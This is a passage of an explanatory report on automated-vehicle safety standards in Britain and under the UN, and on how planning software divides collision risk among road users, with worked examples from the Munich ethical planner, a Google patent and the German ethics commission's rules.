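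Many of the critics thought the standard of a careful and competent driver was too low. They argued that it implied accepting the present number of deaths, and that it was too easy for machines that never get distracted. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (2025), in *Automated vehicles: safety principles statement*, called the standard "a floor, not a ceiling". Other respondents considered it realistic and warned that a higher one would mean longer checks, higher costs and fewer companies entering the market, which would delay any safety benefits.

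The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, three for drivers and three for non-drivers. Its *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that the share of participants who thought the careful and competent driver was a reasonable benchmark rose from 37.9 per cent in a survey before the workshops to 72.6 per cent afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure. The sample was too small and too local to represent the country.

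Participants changed their minds and accepted the benchmark only once they understood, from a graph the organisers showed them, that the careful and competent driver was well above average. They disagreed about how far above average the benchmark should be. Some wanted automated vehicles to outperform the top 5 per cent of drivers, while one participant thought half of all drivers were already careful and competent. The researchers recommended criteria that would tie the benchmark to the standard of "the very best drivers".

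In the draft statement it published on 17 June 2026, the government set the standard as being as safe as careful and competent drivers, and explained only that these drivers are better than average. The workshop participants may therefore have approved a higher standard than the draft's.

### The ten draft principles

The draft has ten principles, which the transport secretary would consider when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle:

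1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code.
2. Keep control of the vehicle at all times.
3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively.
4. Adapt to the road and the weather.
5. Behave predictably.
6. Improve road safety in Great Britain for all.
7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision.
8. Interact safely with the emergency services.
9. Drive autonomously only within the vehicle's design limits.
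10. Take account of the territory where the vehicle will operate.

Most of these describe behaviour rather than results. In *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026), the department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This does not necessarily follow. A driving examiner can infer a good deal about a person from forty minutes of smooth, attentive driving, because people who drive well in ordinary traffic rarely fail to recognise a wheelchair. Software that drives equally well might still fail to recognise one, and some respondents to the call for evidence pointed out that an automated vehicle could be consistently wrong in a particular kind of situation.

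Principle 10 comes closest to defining the human driver used for comparison. Any data about human drivers should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who obey the rules. This removes the worst driving from the benchmark, though such drivers can still be mediocre. The Dutch authority RDW is considering a more demanding definition for automated lane-keeping systems, namely a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

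The government gave several reasons for not setting a standard above the careful and competent driver. Nobody has defined such a standard, and many of the behaviours respondents suggested for it were ones they also expected of careful and competent drivers. A higher British standard would also add to the requirements of the new UN rules, which would slow authorisation and delay the benefits.

The argument about definitions is weaker than the argument about delay. The government concedes that the call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. Courts already use the phrase to judge careless and dangerous driving, but some respondents noted that the case law contains no absolute standard. If a vague benchmark is workable at this level, vagueness alone is not a reason to reject a higher one.

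### Why there is no numerical target

A target such as "half as many deaths as human drivers" would be much clearer. The government rejected it mainly because British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets it. Rough arithmetic supports that reason. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents cites official figures of 1,624 road deaths in Great Britain in 2023. Vehicles there travel roughly 330 billion miles a year, or about 200 million miles per death.

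Suppose a pilot fleet of 100 automated vehicles drives 5 million miles a year and never kills anyone. At the human rate, three deaths would be expected in 600 million miles, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5 per cent. The fleet would therefore have to drive 600 million miles without a death, which would take 120 years, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was safer than human drivers.

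This difficulty is smaller for injuries. Official figures record 135,480 casualties in 2023, more than eighty times the number of deaths, so a pilot could produce useful evidence within several years. But police do not hear about every collision, some forces have had problems with their data, and collision rates vary between types of road. The transport secretary must also decide whether to authorise a vehicle before it has a safety record in Britain. These are good reasons not to make a number the test for authorisation, but weaker reasons to have no numerical target for the fleet later on, since the Act requires the government to report on the fleet's safety every year anyway.

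The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, an association for transport technology, supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published a final statement by early December. This is consistent with *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, in which the roads minister, Simon Lightwood (2026), said the final version would go to Parliament for approval in 2027. The government expects the rest of the British framework by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

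### The UN regulation

Britain's standard closely follows an international one. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for the first global regulations on ADSs, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. It requires an ADS to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver".

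After the vote, the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's member countries of the draft regulation on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object before it can take effect. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and take effect immediately in the countries that have not opted out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of about a month, but the treaty notice governs the timetable.

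Manufacturers will have to show, through a safety case, that their automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk. A safety case is a structured argument backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring the vehicles after approval. A parallel regulation for countries outside the approval treaty takes the same approach rather than setting a single pass mark, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

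This leaves manufacturers much freedom to decide what "competent and careful" means. In May, Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it had applied the phrase. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) allows approaches based on behaviour or on a reference driver, a model of a human driver that the ADS must at least match.

The choice of reference driver can determine whether a vehicle passes a safety test. For example, a pedestrian might step out 30 metres ahead of a vehicle that is travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 7 m/s².

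| Reference driver's response time | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 s | 24 m | Stops 6 m short of the pedestrian |
| 1.6 s | 36 m | Hits the pedestrian at 33 km/h |

Respondents to the British call for evidence gave 1.6 seconds as the reaction time that courts consider reasonable for a human driver. An ADS that hits this pedestrian at 30 km/h does slightly better than a driver who reacts in that time, and much worse than the quicker driver. Either driver could plausibly count as careful and competent. Since countries under the treaty recognise each other's approvals, one authority's lenient reading of that standard could affect pedestrians in other countries, although Britain will also require its own authorisation.

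The motoring federation FIA welcomed the new rules but considers them a beginning. Its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the true test will be how the vehicles perform on real roads.

### Who gets the safety?

All these standards can be met on average while some people end up worse off. Suppose automated vehicles replace most human driving in a region, and the yearly deaths change like this:

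| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 25 | 28 | +12% |
| Everyone else | 75 | 32 | −57% |
| Total | 100 | 60 | −40% |

Forty fewer people die each year, so the region easily achieves a positive risk balance. But nearly all the benefit goes to people inside vehicles or on two wheels, and pedestrians' share of the deaths rises from a quarter to almost half.

Draft Principle 6 addresses this case. Under it, a vehicle should keep danger low for people inside and outside it, without "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Of those who answered the relevant question in the call for evidence, 85 per cent wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Opponents said that the UN rules already covered the matter or that it had nothing to do with road safety.

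It is unclear whether the invented region would breach Principle 6. Pedestrians have not received the better safety "for all" promised in the principle's title. The government also says in the consultation that it believes overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, and the region fails that test. But the principle forbids only a *disproportionate* increase, without stating what the increase should be in proportion to. A company could argue that three more pedestrian deaths are few compared with 43 fewer among everyone else. Pedestrians could answer that any increase is disproportionate when every other group gains. The second reading fits the government's stated belief better. Replacing "any disproportionate increase" with "any increase" would settle the matter, though the rule might then be too rigid for very small changes.

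Risk also depends on how much people walk. If they walk 12 per cent more, 28 deaths represent the same risk per mile as 25 did. If they walk 10 per cent less because they fear the new vehicles, 28 deaths mean the risk per mile has risen by 24 per cent. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents wants regulators to treat such avoidance as a harm in itself, since deaths on a street can fall because people are afraid to cross it.

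A small rise in pedestrian deaths would also be hard to detect, because deaths vary from year to year by chance. A region that averages 25 pedestrian deaths a year will often have 20 or 30. A fall in total deaths from 100 to 60 would stand out from this variation in a single year, but a rise in pedestrian deaths from 25 to 28 would not. Detecting that rise reliably would take more than twenty times as much data. Regulators could therefore confirm that automated vehicles save lives overall long before they could tell that more pedestrians were dying. Several respondents asked for crash data broken down by type of road user. This is necessary, but near misses would probably give an earlier warning because they are far more common.

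### What Waymo's record shows

Real figures are more encouraging than the invented ones. The British consultation cites research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver in the United States, up to January 2025. It compares the fleet's crashes with those of human drivers:

| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|
| Causing serious injury | 85% fewer |
| Injuring pedestrians | 92% fewer |
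| Injuring cyclists | 82% fewer |
| Injuring motorcyclists | 82% fewer |

All three groups of vulnerable road users benefited, pedestrians most of all, so automation does not have to produce the trade-off seen in the invented region. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not depend on police reports, although Waymo supplied the data for this study too.

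The figures cover injuries and cannot show much about deaths. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so ordinary drivers would be expected to kill fewer than one person over the distance Waymo studied. The comparison also depends on using human figures from similar streets, since a city centre has many more pedestrians per mile than a motorway. The government itself takes the results as evidence that Waymo does better than the average driver, which is a lower standard than the one it has chosen. The results also come from one company in American cities, and a rival with different sensors or less cautious planning software could have a quite different record, especially around cyclists.

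### Approve early or wait?

The best argument for early approval is that human drivers continue to kill people while safer vehicles are kept off the road. Suppose automated vehicles could take over a tenth of British driving, which now accounts for 160 deaths a year, and reduce those deaths by 40 per cent, saving 64 lives a year. Suppose also that a stricter standard would raise the reduction to 60 per cent, saving 96 lives a year, but would take two more years to meet.

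| Years from now | Lives saved with early approval | Lives saved with the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 0 |
| 4 | 256 | 192 |
| 6 | 384 | 384 |
| 8 | 512 | 576 |

The stricter standard catches up after six years and then pulls ahead. But if companies that start early improve their software on the road and reach 60 per cent within those six years, the stricter standard never catches up. Supporters of early approval are in effect betting on this improvement.

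Their opponents can answer that companies improve most reliably when they have to. One workshop participant expected firms to put full effort into a new service at first, then let standards slip once people depended on it. Passengers and vehicle makers would also get the benefits of an early start, while pedestrians would share the risk without having chosen it. And a few bad crashes could turn the public against the technology, which would delay the benefits by much more than two years. In DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 36.8 per cent of people surveyed were willing to use an automated vehicle that was as safe as a careful and competent driver, while about three in four were willing to use one that was much safer.

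The example also overstates the benefit of early approval by assuming that a tenth of traffic switches at once. The first British fleets will be small, so few people would die as a direct result of delaying them. More would die if developers need those fleets to learn how to drive safely in Britain, or if a strict standard made them go elsewhere. As a compromise, some respondents suggested making careful and competent driving the initial minimum, which the government would reassess regularly as the technology improved. The draft calls its standard a minimum but contains no date or condition for raising it.

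## How does the software divide risk among people on the road?

A safety standard limits how much harm automated vehicles may cause overall, but the planner in each vehicle still influences who is exposed to that harm. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a vehicle driving with a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. If the vehicle moves towards the cyclist, her risk rises because she has no protection in a collision. If it moves towards the lorry, the risk to its own occupants rises because the lorry is much heavier. Wherever the vehicle drives in the lane, it divides the risk between the cyclist and its occupants.

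Choices about distance and speed also divide risk. A vehicle that pulls out early at a junction saves its passengers time but leaves an approaching driver less room. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, a statement from the ethics institute that helped develop the Munich planner, makes the same point about everyday decisions such as when to brake.

An observer would rarely notice these shifts. Geisslinger compared planners with quite different priorities and found that their paths through a given scene usually looked almost the same. Over 2,000 simulated scenes, however, the small differences led to clearly different amounts of injury. In a few scenes, the paths favoured under different priorities were more than ten metres apart after two seconds.

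### Passing a cyclist

Suppose an automated vehicle comes up behind a cyclist while a car approaches in the opposite lane. The automated vehicle can pass the cyclist narrowly, leave her a wide gap but move closer to the oncoming car, or wait behind her. The table gives invented risks for each manoeuvre, where one unit might be a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, and leaves out the automated vehicle's occupants for now.

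| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Highest risk to one person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: narrow pass | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| B: wide pass | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C: wait behind | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Whether the vehicle passes narrowly or wide depends on how its planner combines the risks. A planner that minimises total risk passes narrowly. A planner passes wide if it minimises the highest risk to any one person (the worst-case rule) or the difference in risk between the two people (the equality rule).

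A programmer can also change the result by giving one person's risk more weight. If the cyclist's risk counts double, the weighted total is 2.5 for the narrow pass and 2.2 for the wide one, so the planner that minimises the total now passes wide as well. It does so at any weight above 1.4.

Once waiting is an option, the total and worst-case rules both favour it, because it has the lowest total risk and the lowest risk for the most exposed person. The equality rule still favours the wide pass, because the two people's risks are closer together with the wide pass (0.8 and 0.7) than with waiting (0.3 and 0). A planner that followed only the equality rule would more than double the cyclist's risk, and endanger a driver who would otherwise face no risk, to make the two more equal.

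The comparison so far has included no penalty for delay. If the planner adds one, the total rule chooses the narrow pass if that penalty exceeds 1.0 unit. With the cyclist's risk counted double, the vehicle overtakes only if the penalty exceeds 1.6 units, and it then passes wide. Under the worst-case rule, the threshold for overtaking is only 0.5 units, because the rule counts the fall in the highest risk from 0.8 to 0.3 and ignores the reduction in the other person's risk. A planner designed to protect the person most at risk can therefore overtake when one that adds up everybody's risk would still wait.

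Suppose the vehicle's occupants face the same risk as the oncoming driver, since the two cars would hit each other. A selfish planner, which counts only its occupants' risk, would then choose the narrow pass over the wide one, and over waiting if the delay counts for more than 0.1 units. The occupants would arrive a little earlier at almost no risk to themselves, while the cyclist would face four times the risk she would have if the vehicle waited.

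A risk limit like the Munich planner's would prevent this. A limit of 0.5 units per person would rule out both passes, so the vehicle would wait, however long the delay.

### How the Munich planner estimates harm

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp published their planner in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. It uses versions of all these rules, but it first has to estimate how badly each person would be hurt. For two road users A and B, it starts with the sudden change in A's speed in a collision:

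Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind who is riding at 18 km/h and weighs 90 kg with her bicycle. Her speed changes by about 30 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. The planner then converts the change in speed into harm, on the scale from 0 to 1:

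H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants c from the American crash records, with c_area depending on which part of the vehicle is hit. They fitted separate curves for protected road users, such as car occupants, and unprotected ones, such as cyclists, so the same change in speed counts as more harmful for a cyclist than for a car occupant, even before accounting for the difference in mass.

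The crash records also made a collision on the driver's side of a car look worse than the same collision on the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger's often is not. A planner that used the data unchanged would have slightly favored hitting cars on the passenger's side. The researchers gave the two sides equal weight, which protects front-seat passengers but discards accurate information about where people usually sit.

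The planner calculates each person's risk at every moment along a path and uses the highest value, R. It does not add up the risks from different moments, because they are not independent. As a result, driving close beside a cyclist for two seconds can get the same score as doing so for an instant.

### Four principles in one formula

The planner combines four principles to divide risk among n road users:

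- **Lowest total:** J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n
- **Equality:** J_E = the average difference in risk over all pairs of road users
- **Worst-off:** J_M = (the greatest harm H to anyone)^γ
- **Responsibility:** J_R = r₁·R₁ + r₂·R₂ + … + rₙ·Rₙ

risk cost = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

The weights w set how much each principle counts. The fifth principle, the maximum acceptable risk, works as a limit outside this formula.

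Unlike the worst-case rule in the cyclist example, the worst-off principle depends only on how severe a collision would be, not on how likely it is. A one-in-a-million crash counts as much as a certain crash of the same severity. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, brings the resulting large numbers into line with the other terms, but it also changes how much severe harms count relative to moderate ones. With an exponent of 10, a harm of 0.8 counts 110 times as much as a harm of 0.5. A programmer who chose that value to scale the numbers would also be deciding that moderate injuries should barely count.

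The responsibility principle gives less weight to a person's risk if that person helped to cause the danger. If the responsibility term r is 0.5, the planner is meant to count half of the risk. The software works out everywhere a road user could legally and physically go, and treats someone who collides outside that area as responsible. It also assigns every motor vehicle a small share of responsibility based on its mass. Finally, it considers who had room to avoid the collision, so a driver who runs into the back of another car bears more of the responsibility.

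If the cyclist had broken a rule and her r were 0.5, the narrow pass would count as 0.7 and the wide pass as 1.15. The narrow pass, which endangers her most, would then have an even larger advantage in the planner's comparison. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software can hardly distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker.

The preprint keeps r below 1 so that everyone's risk still counts, and it says that the planner never tries to raise a responsible person's risk without some benefit. Its formulas don't quite guarantee this, because they divide the total risk, but not the responsibility term, by the number of road users. With two road users and an r of 0.6, the planner would subtract more for a responsible person's risk than it had added, so endangering them would lower the cost. Dividing both terms by the number of road users solves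 the problem. The omission is probably a slip in notation, but in a vehicle's code it would make the planner favour hurting people who break the rules.

The equality principle has its own difficulty, because the vehicle has more information about its own risks than about other people's. It can estimate its risk of colliding with each of five cars around it, but for each of those cars it estimates only the risk of colliding with the vehicle. If the planner added up the vehicle's five risks, the vehicle would seem to be in much more danger than anyone else, and the planner would protect it at their expense. The planner therefore considers each possible collision separately and compares the risks to the two sides. It still can't account for a lorry beyond the range of its sensors that may be about to force an oncoming car sideways.

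### What happened in the simulations

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenes from towns, country roads and motorways. They compared it with a selfish planner and a standard planner that has no risk terms in its cost function. When all principles had equal weight, their planner greatly reduced the highest risks, compared with the selfish planner, to vulnerable road users (people without a protective shell, such as pedestrians and cyclists). The highest risks to the vehicle were similar with both planners.

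For the dissertation, Geisslinger repeated the comparison with weights of 0.53 for lowest total, 0.35 for worst-off and 0.12 for equality. He averaged these weights from an online survey of 247 people, mostly young men and mainly from Germany. He also ran each of the three principles alone. Harm here is the estimated chance of a serious or worse injury, so the sums below are roughly the number of such injuries to expect from all collisions in the 2,000 scenes.

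| Planner | Own vehicle | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| No risk terms | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Planners that minimised risk, either to themselves or to everyone, did far better than the one that ignored it. Even minimising only the planner's own risk nearly halved the total, since avoiding a collision usually protects both sides.

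The combined planner caused less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the selfish one. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of risk from them to the automated vehicle, but harm rose more for people in other vehicles (by 1.07, about a third) than for the automated vehicle's own occupants (by 0.51). Total harm fell by only 0.33, or a third of one serious injury in 2,000 scenes, which is too little to show that one planner is safer overall.

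Adding the equality and worst-off principles achieved little. A planner that only minimised total risk protected vulnerable road users almost as well as the planner that combined all the principles, and it caused slightly less harm overall. Most of the improvement over the selfish planner therefore seems to come from counting other people's risk at all, rather than from the particular fairness formula.

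On its own, the worst-off principle caused vulnerable road users more harm than the selfish planner did, although it is meant to protect whoever would suffer most. This is probably because it ignores how likely each collision is. To avoid a terrible but very unlikely collision, it may accept a slightly milder one that is much more likely. The equality principle protected vulnerable road users best, but total harm was about a third higher than with the lowest-total planner. Similarly, in the cyclist example, it makes people's risks more equal partly by putting others in more danger.

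A limit on risk made more difference than the choice between the selfish and combined planners. In one test, the vehicle followed a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit it overtook, because the planner accepted more risk the further the vehicle's speed fell below the target. With a limit of one in ten million it stayed behind, although it had no rule about scooters or overtaking. The limit worked when the planner forecast two seconds ahead, but not reliably when it forecast only one, because the danger of meeting a lorry was then beyond the forecast.

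Geisslinger also added different limits to the combined planner across all 2,000 scenes:

| Maximum acceptable risk | Total harm |
|---|---|
| No limit | 15.21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.13 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.32 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12.00 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.73 |

The best limit reduced harm by 21 per cent but had little effect on how the harm was divided. The strictest limit did slightly worse, which Geisslinger attributes to the simulation. Other road users in the simulation follow fixed paths and never react, so a vehicle that slows down for safety may be hit from behind by a car whose driver would have braked in reality.

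The fixed paths affect all these results. They also prevented any test of the responsibility principle, because only the automated vehicle could avoid a collision. Many of the scenes were deliberately difficult, so the harm totals do not predict injuries in normal traffic. The planner allowed only for uncertainty about where others would go, not for mistakes in detecting them.

### Can the principles work together?

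Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles directly oppose each other in certain situations.

They do oppose each other in the cyclist example, where the lowest total favours the narrow pass and equality the wide one. Geisslinger treats such conflicts as a reason to combine the principles, and gives a case in which each would go wrong by itself:

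| Principle used alone | What it chooses | What it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total | A 50% chance of harm 1.0 for one person, no risk for the other | A 50% chance of harm 0.6 for each |
| Equality | Certain harm of 1.0 for both | A 10% chance of harm 0.1 for one person, no risk for the other |
| Worst-off | Certain harm of 0.6 for one person and 0.5 for the other | A 50% chance of harm 1.0 for each |

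Combining principles prevents the most absurd results. A planner could minimise the average risk plus a weighted equality term. In the cyclist example, if delay carries no penalty, this planner waits behind the cyclist unless equality has more than three times the weight of average risk. If waiting is impossible, it passes wide when equality has more than a tenth of the weight of average risk. No principle establishes whether that weight should be a twentieth or a fifth, but the choice determines which of the two people faces more danger.

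Kirchmair and Paulo are therefore right that the principles conflict, but every cost function balances conflicting aims, so this does not show that the planner is badly built. It does mean that a company cannot justify its vehicle's behaviour just by listing the principles in the code, because the same list with different weights can produce the opposite manoeuvre.

The objection about context may be more damaging. The philosopher John Rawls proposed the worst-off principle for the basic institutions of a society, whose effects people have to live with all their lives. The Munich planner applies it to a choice of path that it makes ten times a second, and removes probability from the calculation. The simulated results for the principle suggest that it does not transfer well to driving.

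### Risk from the other person's point of view

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the automated vehicle. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, a February 2026 paper by Leon Tolksdorf and three colleagues, argues that this misses part of the danger. Suppose an automated vehicle overtakes through a slower car's blind spot and then moves in front of it. The automated vehicle has a clear view and may calculate that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver, who did not see it coming, may feel in danger and react badly.

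As Tolksdorf and colleagues say, the Munich planner does not account for this difference in knowledge. They also say it does not account for differences in how badly each side would be hurt, but its harm model calculates a separate change in speed for each side and treats unprotected people differently.

Their own planner can minimise risk from any of three perspectives:

- **Egoistic:** J_e = (w / N) · Σ γ·R_vehicle
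- **Altruistic:** J_a = (w / N) · Σ γ·R_other
- **Collective:** J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

R_vehicle is the risk that a collision with another road user poses to the automated vehicle, given what the vehicle knows. R_other is the risk to that road user, given what that user probably knows about the vehicle. The sum covers all N other road users and every step of the planned path. The factor γ sets how much each step counts, and w sets how much risk counts relative to progress along the route.

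The researchers ran 683 simulated scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merging lanes and 65 came from recordings of an American motorway. They ran each scenario seven times. The egoistic planner needed only one run. The altruistic and collective planners each had three, with other road users' uncertainty about what the vehicle would do next set to low, moderate or high.

The collective planner raised the vehicle's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent compared with the egoistic one, and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. At one T-junction, the egoistic planner turned left in front of an approaching car, while the collective and altruistic planners let it pass first. The purely altruistic planner did worst overall. Compared with the collective planner, it put the vehicle at much more risk without consistently making others much safer.

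Protecting others had very little effect on how far the vehicle travelled. In the three groups of scenarios, the average distance covered under the collective planner was between 1.2 per cent shorter and 1.7 per cent longer than under the egoistic one. In most of the merging runs, the vehicle went further under the collective planner. It accelerated into a narrow gap between two cars when other drivers could easily predict what it would do. Otherwise, it slowed down and took a larger gap behind both cars.

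However, four-fifths of the scenarios are T-junctions, so the average percentages mostly reflect one kind of manoeuvre. Other road users do not react in this simulation either. A real driver would usually brake if a vehicle turned across his path, which would make egoistic planning less dangerous than it appears but would leave that driver to avoid the crash. The simulation also ignores the risk that other road users pose to one another, so it would not count a collision between two cars that swerved to avoid the automated vehicle.

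The other drivers' uncertainty is the weakest part, because there are still very few models of what people expect an automated vehicle to do. The researchers set the three levels of uncertainty by hand and gave everyone in a scenario the same level. They also assumed that other people expect, on average, exactly the path the vehicle has planned, with a bell-shaped spread of error around it. That assumption fails in the blind-spot example, where the driver doesn't expect the vehicle to take that path.

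The collective cost is a version of the total rule because it adds the risks on both sides of every possible collision. It has no term for equality or for the person worst off. But it might still treat the cyclist differently from a planner that uses only its own view. She cannot see a vehicle behind her, so she may wobble or steer around a pothole just as it passes. Allowing for this might raise her risk from 1.2 to 1.8 for the narrow pass and from 0.7 to 0.9 for the wide one. The totals would then be 1.9 and 1.7, so the vehicle would pass wide even without a special weight for cyclists.

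*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes judging planned paths by the reasons of the people they affect, rather than by risk alone. These people may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently. For example, a cyclist wants room, a passenger wants to arrive, and a legislator wants the vehicle to stay on its side of a solid line. Comparing their reasons makes the disagreement easier to see than a single risk score does, but somebody still has to decide whose reasons prevail.

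### Google's table of bad events

The academic planners above have published formulas, but companies rarely put a number on the harms their vehicles might cause. Google did so in a patent it applied for in 2012, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), which describes a vehicle that weighs the benefit of a better view against the dangers of moving to get it.

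In their example, the vehicle has stopped behind a large truck that partly hides a traffic light. It could move into the left-hand lane to see the light better. The software lists the bad events that might follow, gives each a magnitude, and multiplies this by the probability:

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
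| Being hit by an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Being hit from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Being hit by the large truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Losing useful information from the camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Losing information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Spoiling a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

If the vehicle does not plan to turn right, the penalties for changing lanes add up to 8. The patent assigns a value of 100 to full knowledge of the traffic light, and changing lanes would raise the chance of reading the light correctly from 60 to 90 per cent, so the benefit is 30. The resulting score of 22 is above the example's threshold of 10, so the vehicle changes lanes. If it does plan to turn right, the penalties add up to 58 and it stays in its lane.

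Hitting a pedestrian has by far the largest magnitude, five times that of a crash with an oncoming vehicle, but it contributes only 1 to the total, while the missed turn contributes 50. In this example, the missed turn counts for nearly eight times as much as all the possible collisions together. The magnitudes also imply that the vehicle would accept up to a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian to avoid missing one right turn. Few people would openly defend that trade, but it is hard to notice in a table where the pedestrian's number looks so large.

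In their patent, Teller and Lombrozo also allow the software to count the annoyance of passengers, or of people in other vehicles, as a bad event. They suggest that a collision with a police car or ambulance may deserve a higher magnitude than one with an ordinary vehicle. They do not explain whether the higher magnitude would account for the people inside the ambulance, those waiting for it, or both.

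The patent doesn't show how any vehicle drives, because it describes the details of its example as illustrative and companies often patent methods they never use. In August 2022 Waymo received another patent with the same title, also credited to Teller and Lombrozo. This shows that the company remained interested in the method, but not that it adopted these magnitudes.

### Do companies publish their weights?

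No company appears to have published the weights its vehicles use to divide risk among road users. Geisslinger notes that developers such as Waymo and Cruise have published reports on their approach to safety, largely by choice. He would like companies to report similarly on the ethics of their software, but recognises that publishing all of it could reveal trade secrets to competitors.

A company could disclose how its software weighs risk without releasing the code. For example, it could state how much delay its planner accepts to reduce a cyclist's risk by a given amount, or whether the planner counts a passenger's injury more heavily than a pedestrian's. Competitors would learn little from this about how to build a planner, but lawyers might find it very useful in lawsuits over crashes.

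Even this would be difficult for a company whose vehicles use a learned driving policy. Geisslinger regards disclosure as workable only where people can interpret the software. The company could publish the rewards it used in training, but these would not show how much room the network had learned from recordings of human drivers to give cyclists.

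## What does the law forbid the software to weigh?

Companies keep the weights in their planners secret and may choose most of them freely, but Germany and the European Union have banned a few. The two sets of rules are very similar. The German rules originated with the ethics commission that adopted the positive risk balance in 2017.

### The German Ethics Commission

Germany's transport minister set up the commission in 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its fourteen members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) lays down twenty rules, and the ninth deals with accidents that a vehicle can no longer avoid:

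- The software may not distinguish between people by personal features, such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution.
- It may not offset victims against one another, for example by killing one person to save two.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who help to create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

The members never fully reconciled the ban on offsetting with the allowance for reducing injuries. Rule 9 also leaves open who counts as uninvolved. Someone sitting outside a café clearly does, but a cyclist in traffic arguably helps to create risk, though much less than a lorry driver.

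Another rule requires a vehicle to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents an injury to a person. The commission knew that this could have bad results, for instance if the property were a road tanker full of oil or part of a big city's power supply. It adopted the rule anyway, because programmers could implement it and it promised to reduce harm in most cases.

The commission declined to give a rule for choosing between one human life and another. German lawyers have argued about such choices since at least 1915, when Josef Kohler invented a case that Kirchmair (2023) recalls in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. A driver who cannot stop steers aside and kills one person, but others would have died if he had gone straight on. Kohler thought the courts should certainly not punish him. The commission agreed that such a driver may be free of blame, even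 though he acts unlawfully. But a court excuses one person afterwards, in light of special circumstances, whereas a programmer would be instructing every vehicle in advance.

### The ruling on hijacked aircraft

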